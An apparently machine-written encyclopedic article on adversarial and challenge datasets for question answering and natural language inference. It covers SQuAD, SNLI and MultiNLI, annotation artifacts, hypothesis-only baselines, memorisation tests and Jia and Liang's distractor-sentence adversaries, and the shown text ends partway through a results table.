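# Adversarial and challenge datasets for question answering and natural language inference

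## Question answering, language inference and their benchmarks

Adversarial and challenge datasets are collections of test examples that researchers build to find out how a language-processing system arrives at its answers. Many of them test question answering, in which a system receives a passage and a question about it, or natural language inference (NLI), in which it receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Three large benchmarks for these tasks appeared between 2015 and 2017 (SQuAD for question answering, SNLI and MultiNLI for inference), and scores rose quickly. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage they tested, and the scores of leading systems dropped by about half.

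### The two tasks

In extractive question answering, the answer is always a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a passage that defines precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause, not a location. The system gets no list of options, so it has to choose from every span in the passage, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 of them.

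In NLI, the given text is the premise, and the statement to judge against it is the hypothesis. The three possible labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs can't run and sit at once.

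Entailment here is looser than the logician's notion. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes the guidelines of an early dataset, which told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable though not certain. (Recognizing textual entailment, or RTE, is the older name for the task. It began as a two-way decision, entailed or not, and according to AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, the three-way version arrived in 2008.)

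Contradiction needs a convention too. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying each premise and its hypothesis to one scene, so that annotators could safely assume that a dog mentioned in both was the same dog.

### How crowd workers wrote the benchmarks

To build SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia and extracted 23,215 paragraphs. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest span that answered each. The interface prompted them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. The workers wrote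 107,785 questions in total. The training set received 80% of the articles, and the development set, used for tuning, and the test set received 10% each. Because people disagree about where an answer starts and stops, other workers supplied at least two more answers for every development and test question.

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has 570,152 pairs, all but 20,000 of them for training. About 2,500 workers saw captions from an existing collection of photo descriptions, without the photos. For each caption they wrote three new ones, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Each pair's initial label records which of the three the worker was asked to write. This procedure left telltale patterns in the hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, by asking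 four more workers to label each one. The gold label, which counts as correct, is the one chosen by at least three of the five people. All five agreed on 58% of the checked pairs. About 2% had no majority, and standard evaluations leave those out.

Photo captions describe visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept SNLI's writing procedure and voting rule but replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Only five genres appear in the training set. Half of the test pairs come from those five (the "matched" set) and half from the other five (the "mismatched"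 set).

### Scores and systems

NLI benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of examples on which the system's label matches the gold label. The three labels appear in nearly equal numbers, so a system that always gives the most common one scores 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on matched MultiNLI.

For spans the equivalent measure is exact match, the share of questions on which the system returns one of the reference answers word for word. That is harsh on an answer which is nearly right, so SQuAD also uses token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

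F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores punctuation and articles, so the reference counts as four words and the system's answer as two, both of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The same answer scores zero on exact match. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. The dataset score is the average over questions, usually written out of 100.

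People don't get perfect scores on SQuAD either. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set, mostly because of disagreements like the monsoon one. *NewsQA*, which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. The human score therefore depends on how it is measured, but systems approached it quickly. The first baseline, a logistic regression with hand-designed features, reached 51.0 F1, and before the end of 2016 *NewsQA* cited a published model at 77.8.

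The attention-based readers of 2016 to 2018, such as BiDAF for questions and ESIM for NLI, are neural networks that learn the task from the benchmark's own training set. They use adjustable weights, called attention, for how much each word of one text bears on each word of the other. Pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn to fill in blanked-out words across billions of words of ordinary text, and are then fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of a particular task. Prompted language models take the task as a written instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, and usually need no further training for it. Researchers have also used the older benchmarks to test these newer systems. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluated large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI.

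### What a held-out test set cannot show

In the usual protocol, which Potts describes in *Analysis methods in NLP*, researchers create a dataset by a single process, divide it into training and test portions, put the test portion away until development is over, and report the final score as an estimate of how well the system generalises. This catches memorising. In SNLI, for example, no caption occurs in more than one portion, so a system that had only stored its training answers would do badly on the test.

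Testing on a random split of a dataset doesn't catch a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most benchmark examples without being a valid way to do the task. Schlegel (2021), in *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding*, constructs a deliberately silly example in which a passage about a football match has an arrow printed just before the name that answers the question. A model trained on passages like this can ignore the question and return whatever follows the arrow. It scores very well on a random split because the test passages have arrows too. Real cues are subtler, such as the word "not", which crowd workers often insert when they need a contradiction, as Linzen (2020) notes in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*. A random split misses these cues as well, because any correlation in the training data will hold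 approximately in the test data.

Test accuracy may barely distinguish a valid method from a shortcut. Suppose the two agree on 95% of the examples that the process generates. On a test set of 10,000 pairs, they would disagree on about 500, so the shortcut would score at most about five points below a flawless method. Even a valid method isn't expected to be flawless, since an individual annotator's label on SNLI matched the gold label only 89% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a system that scores 90% is following the shortcut with a few extra errors or using a valid method with somewhat more.

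In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer gave the answer away. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source or process, can distinguish these rules, and it must vary the feature that a rule uses. Varying the sizes, for example, would reveal a network that counts pixels but not one that relies on position.

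The mismatched half of MultiNLI is a mild out-of-distribution test. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones, which suggests that it generalises well across genres. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses in both halves, following much the same instructions, so any habit of theirs that reveals the label carries over from one half to the other.

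Test sets sampled from ordinary text contain rare constructions about as rarely as ordinary text does, so errors on these constructions have little effect on the overall score. If one test pair in a hundred depends on the order of two events, a system that gets every such pair wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy.

By 2019 fine-tuned models had beaten human annotators on some of these test sets. Linzen calls the comparison arguably unfair, because the models had seen hundreds of thousands of examples produced by the same process as the test, while the annotators had to rely on their general command of the language.

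### Challenge datasets and their forerunners

A challenge dataset is a set of examples built to test a suspected weakness that the ordinary test set does not reveal. The developer trains a system in the usual way and then scores it on these new examples, which need not resemble the training data. Some challenge datasets consist of adversarial examples, which are made or chosen because a model fails on them while people still answer correctly. Others, as Potts notes, test whether a system has learned something specific, such as how negation works or what number words mean, and are not meant to trick it. Researchers also call challenge datasets stress tests, challenge sets or test suites.

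Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace challenge datasets to the hand-built test suites of the 1990s, whose makers wanted systematic coverage and control over the data, which a sample of natural text can't give. The landmark test suite for inference is FraCaS, from a European project that ended in a report by Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), *Using the Framework*. Linguists wrote its 346 short problems on nine topics, from quantifiers to verbs of belief. Each problem has one or more premises and a question to answer with yes, no or don't know.

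Two FraCaS problems show the method. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail that no delegate finished the report, since someone may have finished it late. Deleting "on time" is safe after "some" but not after "no", so a system that compares the words and ignores the quantifier will get one of the problems wrong. FraCaS is limited as a benchmark because it is far too small to train a neural network on and 52% of its answers are a plain yes, according to MacCartney's machine-readable edition, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*.

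Test suites then went out of fashion for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass suspect that large-scale statistical evaluation replaced them. One exception was *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation* (Rimell, Clark and Steedman, 2009), which tested parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It collected about 700 sentences containing a difficult kind of grammatical link. In "the book that she said he had read", the object of "read" is "book", and any number of words can come between them. Parsers were getting good average scores at the time, but off-the-shelf ones recovered between 25% and 59% of these links. In a talk of the same title, Rimell (2009) argued that these results were low enough to call into question the standard score as a general measure of parsing ability.

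The Winograd schemas were the closest in aim to the later work. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a test of common sense that "cheap tricks" could not pass. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one schema, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the system has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the suitcase, but it becomes the trophy when "small" is changed to "large". Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer twice and scores exactly 50% on the pair.

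According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples of the Winograd Schema Challenge came in 2018 and scored 57.1%, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 90.1% a year later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the systems that passed 90% had been fine-tuned on problems of this kind. Levesque had wanted to test common sense, but it is hard to say how much of their score came from common sense and how much from practice on the format.

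## Answering from part of the input

On the most widely used NLI benchmarks, a system that receives only one of the two sentences does a good deal better than guessing. It should do no better, because the label describes how the two sentences relate. The margin over guessing is a rough measure of how much information about the label the one sentence contains.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the test. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The score to beat is that of a system that always gives the most common label.

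In NLI the hidden part is usually the premise, which makes the classifier a hypothesis-only model. It is trained from scratch to show how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Blanking out the premise for a model already trained on full pairs would instead show how that model performs on unfamiliar input.

### The words that give labels away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. FastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

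They put this down to annotation artifacts, patterns left by the way annotators wrote the data that give away the label. To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the label together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. PMI is therefore zero for a word that is independent of the label and positive for a word that appears with the label more often than chance would predict. PMI also equals log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ], which is easier to work out by hand.

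*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) analyses a sample of SNLI training pairs in which "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of all pairs, so the word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.84 / 0.333), or 0.92 with natural logarithms. "Consuming" has nearly the same PMI with entailment, 0.88, but it occurs only ten times in the sample, eight of them in entailments, which could easily be chance. Gururangan and colleagues handled such rare words by adding 100 to the count of every word with every label. "Sleeping" then has about 1,567 contradictions out of 2,047 and its PMI falls to 0.83, while "consuming" has 108 entailments out of 310 and its PMI falls to 0.04.

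Many of the cues look like shortcuts for finishing the work quickly. To write a contradiction, a worker could use "nobody", "no" or "never", or say that the person in the photo is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Cats also appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the captions are about dogs. For an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a generic one (a guitar became an instrument, a beach became outdoors) or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, they added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative, or a purpose or cause (often with "because") that was plausible but not mentioned in the caption.

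Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

Some of these cues may come from the instructions given to SNLI's annotators. In the instructions' example about two dogs, the entailment mentions "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest cues for entailment. The neutral hypothesis ends in a purpose clause. The contradiction puts the pets on a couch, and in Proebsting and Poliak's sample, 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions.

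No short list of words explains the 67%, however, because even the most telling words are infrequent. This suggests that workers used many different tricks. Phrases also help predict the label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that a hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI using only single telltale words, and 64.4% when it could also use patterns of up to three words. For instance, hypotheses containing "video games" are labelled contradiction 85.2% of the time.

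The pairs that contain these cues can all be labelled correctly. A dog is an animal, and "nobody is outside" does contradict a premise about two people in a garden. The fault is that too many of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions. Feng and colleagues point out that checking the pairs one at a time can't reveal such a fault, because it exists only across the dataset. Deletion is also a poor remedy, because removing every pair in which "animal" signals entailment would remove the examples from which a model could learn that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance the cues across the labels.

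### Easy and Hard examples

Even if a dataset is leaky, models trained on full pairs may not exploit the leak. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard subset, which it had got wrong. They then trained three leading attention-based models on the usual training data and scored them on both subsets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

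| Test set | System | Full | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| MultiNLI matched | ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| MultiNLI matched | DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
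| MultiNLI mismatched | DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The gaps run from 21 to 30 points, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems rely heavily on artifacts. That is reasonable, but the gap isn't a precise measure of reliance. A system that copied fastText would score zero on Hard by construction, and these systems scored between 56% and 73%, so they were making substantial use of the premise. Hard examples may also be harder for reasons other than artifacts, such as a subtler inference or a more doubtful label.

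Pretrained encoders narrowed the gap between SNLI Hard and the full test set but did not close it. Liu and colleagues reported 80.3% for BERT and 82.7% for RoBERTa on the Hard subset, compared with 90.5% and 91.7% on the full test set. They also built a stricter subset, in which every pattern strongly tied to a label points to the wrong label. One hypothesis in it reads "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the premise describes a bare-chested man doing just that, and the label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this subset and 98.9% on its easy counterpart.

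A Hard subset can still contain artifacts. Sorting examples by one cue can produce another. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that the label is something else. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in *Don't Learn, Ground*. They ranked the three hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases, and labelled the most similar one the entailment and the least similar the contradiction. This crude method did better on Hard examples than on Easy ones. Their samples were small, under 300 hypotheses each, but the result suggests that word overlap is a more useful cue in the Hard subset.

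A hypothesis-only model can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as overlap between them. Feng and colleagues showed this with a modified version of SNLI. They added one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair of letters gave the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. Each letter appeared equally often with all three labels, so one letter alone revealed nothing, but a model that saw both could label every example correctly without reading the sentences.

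They then found a natural case in SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%. With the last noun of the premise added to its input, it scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. When the added noun was "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, since children in photo captions who face a camera are usually smiling.

### Beyond SNLI and MultiNLI

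Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets. On six, it scored higher than always guessing the most common label would. They grouped the datasets by how their pairs were made. SNLI and MultiNLI are "elicited", since people wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. The classifier made its largest relative gains on these two, doubling the score of the most common label on SNLI and beating it by more than half on MultiNLI. In the five "judged" datasets, people labelled pairs that already existed. The classifier gained five to seven points on two of these, SciTail and JOCI, and nothing on the other three. Results on the three "recast" datasets, which programs had converted from other language tasks, showed no common pattern.

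Two of the recast datasets show that a hypothesis can reveal its label through more than word choice. FN+ contains sentences in which a program replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"), and the classifier seems to have learned to use this. In a sample of hypotheses it classified correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

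On SPR, which asks about properties of the participants in an event, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, better than any published system with access to both sentences. But many of SPR's hypotheses resemble "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anybody can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias. The model has learned something true about the world, but it still isn't judging the hypothesis against the premise.

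Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested five question answering benchmarks with either the question or the passage hidden. They hid the question by pairing each passage with a random question, and hid the passage by replacing it with random words and scattering the candidate answers among them. Some of the benchmarks were poor tests of reading. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of computer-generated stories, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the model given the full input. In the Children's Book Test, where the question is a sentence with a word missing, one model supplied missing verbs more accurately without the preceding story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

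On SQuAD, a system that scored 79.1 F1 with both the passage and the question scored only 14.8 with the passage alone and 4.0 with the question alone, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. Yet adding one sentence to each SQuAD passage halved the scores of leading systems. A system that looks for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question uses both texts, so tests that remove one of them won't detect this shortcut.

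### Whether success on part of the input is cheating

High hypothesis-only scores show that a model could ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa does. They picked SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote only the premise so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a green field. The new premise puts the girl on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

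A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would get nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa, trained on full pairs, got between 76% and 90% right on five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The paper's title slightly overstates the model's success, but the experiment shows that the model used the premise most of the time, even when the hypothesis suggested a different label.

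In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve current language models the answer choices from multiple-choice exams without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models had no training set of question-less examples that could teach them the exam writers' habits, so Balepur and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote out before answering.

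Some of the models' reasoning was shallow. Given only the choices of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When they tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, their version matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly, compared with 9% if they answered wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. Still, inferring the question takes some of the knowledge that the exam is meant to test. A good score on half the input was fairly damning for fastText, which can only count words, but it is much less so for a model that can infer the question.

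### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models are cheaper than crowd workers, but the hypotheses they write can be even easier to label without the premise. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models SNLI's original instructions and trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on the models' hypotheses. The classifiers scored 86% on hypotheses by Mistral 7B, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 96% on those by GPT-4, compared with 72% on those by humans.

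The models were more repetitive than people. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, including one for a premise about two women hiking. A simple classifier that used only ten words as features scored over 60% on each model's data, but on human SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The models' hypotheses also share some patterns with those written by crowd workers. A BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on hypotheses by the same people who wrote its training data.

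Those models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak used their output unfiltered. More recent work suggests that the problem persists but that instructions help. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write examples about Southeast Asian culture under rules against the known cues. The rules prohibited contradictions by simple negation, "might" in neutral hypotheses, and differences of more than four words in length between hypotheses for the same premise. In a pilot, some frequent words still correlated with particular labels, so the team banned those words too.

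They then discarded or rewrote any pair that either a word-counting classifier or DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder, could label correctly. Only 2.07% of 23,712 pairs passed the first round. That figure overstates the leakage because DeBERTa was given both sentences, so some of its correct answers must have come from valid inference.

### Shortcuts or memorised test items

SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, so large language models may also have been trained on their test items and could recall the answers even when part of an item is missing. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish this recall from the use of artifacts by testing eight language models and several fine-tuned encoders on items with whole classes of words removed.

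Removing the nouns destroys much of the sentences' meaning. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" becomes "A sank in the", and so does the same sentence about the Atlantic, so a reader cannot tell that the originals conflict. But cues such as "not" and "never" remain. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the test on MultiNLI's matched development set and on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which has fewer such cues because people wrote its hypotheses to make a strong model fail.

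Their measure of robustness, R, is the percentage of a system's above-chance performance that remains after the change:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so R, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains, is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72. Raw scores can mislead for language models, because some of them favour a single answer when the input is damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the noun-less MultiNLI items, and its raw accuracy implies an R of only 22. When a model gives a score for each possible answer, subtracting that answer's average across all items removes a constant preference. With this correction, DeepSeek's R is 49.

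Every system that answers directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion parameter versions of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

If memorised items were the explanation, robustness should go with exposure. Three checks gave no sign of it:

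- The authors hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. Once they excluded words that the model could copy from the other sentence, it recovered about as many from ANLI as from MultiNLI.
- They measured how probable a model found the rarest tokens in each item, since text from pretraining tends to get higher values. OLMo 3 32B gave its highest to the first two rounds of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia.
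- They searched OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the items. It contained the premises of over 70% of items in those two ANLI rounds but only 21% in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset seldom appeared.

The more familiar text was therefore less robust. Within each dataset, items whose premise appeared in the pretraining data also fared no better than the rest. Seven of 80 such comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

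There is stronger evidence that some models use shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their own hypothesis-only classifier and used it to split MultiNLI into easy and hard items, much as Gururangan and colleagues had. Without nouns, Qwen and the two OLMo models lost 2 to 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", these models lost more on the easy items. The four models queried through a cloud service didn't show this pattern on MultiNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items without nouns. Memorisation remains possible for these four, since their training data are unknown.

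Because MultiNLI and ANLI differ in more than cues, the authors created new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which weren't among the models under test, wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers. After the authors dropped disputed and flagged items, 368 remained: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the best-known cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. The table gives R without nouns.

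| System | MultiNLI | ANLI | New, MultiNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
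| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight language models kept more on the items in MultiNLI's style, though for DeepSeek the difference is slight. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Since none of the models can have memorised these items, this is the study's best evidence that shortcuts are enough to produce the robustness seen on MultiNLI.

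Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, is an exception on the older benchmarks. It did better on intact ANLI items (77.9%) than on intact MultiNLI items (71.8%), and it kept nearly as much of its performance without nouns on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But on the new items its results were like those of the other models. The authors ran it on only 400 items per benchmark and had no answer scores with which to correct its results, so it is too early to say whether reasoning models in general are exceptions to the contrast between benchmarks.

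The models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items without cues when all the words were left in place. Evidently a model can benefit from artifacts on MultiNLI and still draw the inference without them. However, the items are fairly easy. Most got a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the authors kept an item only if the label matched the intended one. The instructions also did not remove every cue, since the hypothesis-only classifier still got 41.9% on these items, compared with 65.5% on those in MultiNLI's style.

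## Adding misleading sentences to a passage

A tester can catch a system that finds answers by matching words by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang (2017) did this to SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives John Elway. An ensemble of BiDAF models, which pools the predictions of several trained copies, answered correctly until they appended the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered "Jeff Dean", although the added sentence gives a different number and a different game from the question.

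Jia and Liang call a procedure that alters test examples in this way an adversary. An adversary A takes a passage p, a question q and its answer a, sometimes along with the model f under test, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the altered examples:

Adv(f) = (1/N) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here N is the number of test examples, the sum runs over all of them, and v is the score on one example (F1 for SQuAD). Without A, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

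The number is meaningful only if the adversary's altered examples meet two conditions. Each must be valid, so that a person reading the new passage would still judge the stated answer correct. Otherwise a system could lose accuracy despite reading the passage well. Each must also be close to the original. Jia and Liang don't define closeness precisely, but they add just one sentence at the end of the passage and change nothing else. A sentence at the start would displace the one that usually states the topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

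### Four ways to write the distractor

AddSent, their main adversary, builds its sentence from the question in four steps.

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with a close neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors that puts words with similar uses near each other. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
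2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang wrote a stock answer for each of 26 types. The real answer here is a proper noun that their software didn't recognise as a named entity, and the stock answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. One of about 50 handwritten grammatical rules turns the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
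4. Five crowd workers independently correct the sentence's grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer. AddSent tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

If the first step changes nothing, or no sentence remains after the fourth, the example stays as it was. The adversarial score therefore includes some unaltered examples.

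AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks a surviving one at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that confuse the model. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 more common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a completely wrong span 0.3, its expected F1 is 0.7. A word that lowers this to 0.6 counts as progress even though the model's top answer hasn't changed. The search stops when the top answer shares no words with the right one. If this hasn't happened after three passes, AddAny adds four new random starting points and continues with all of them for up to three more passes. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's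 words, to test whether common words alone can distract a model.

### Scores of systems and people

Jia and Liang tested two kinds of attention-based model, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. The table gives F1 scores, with those of crowd workers in the last row.

| Reader | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
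| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
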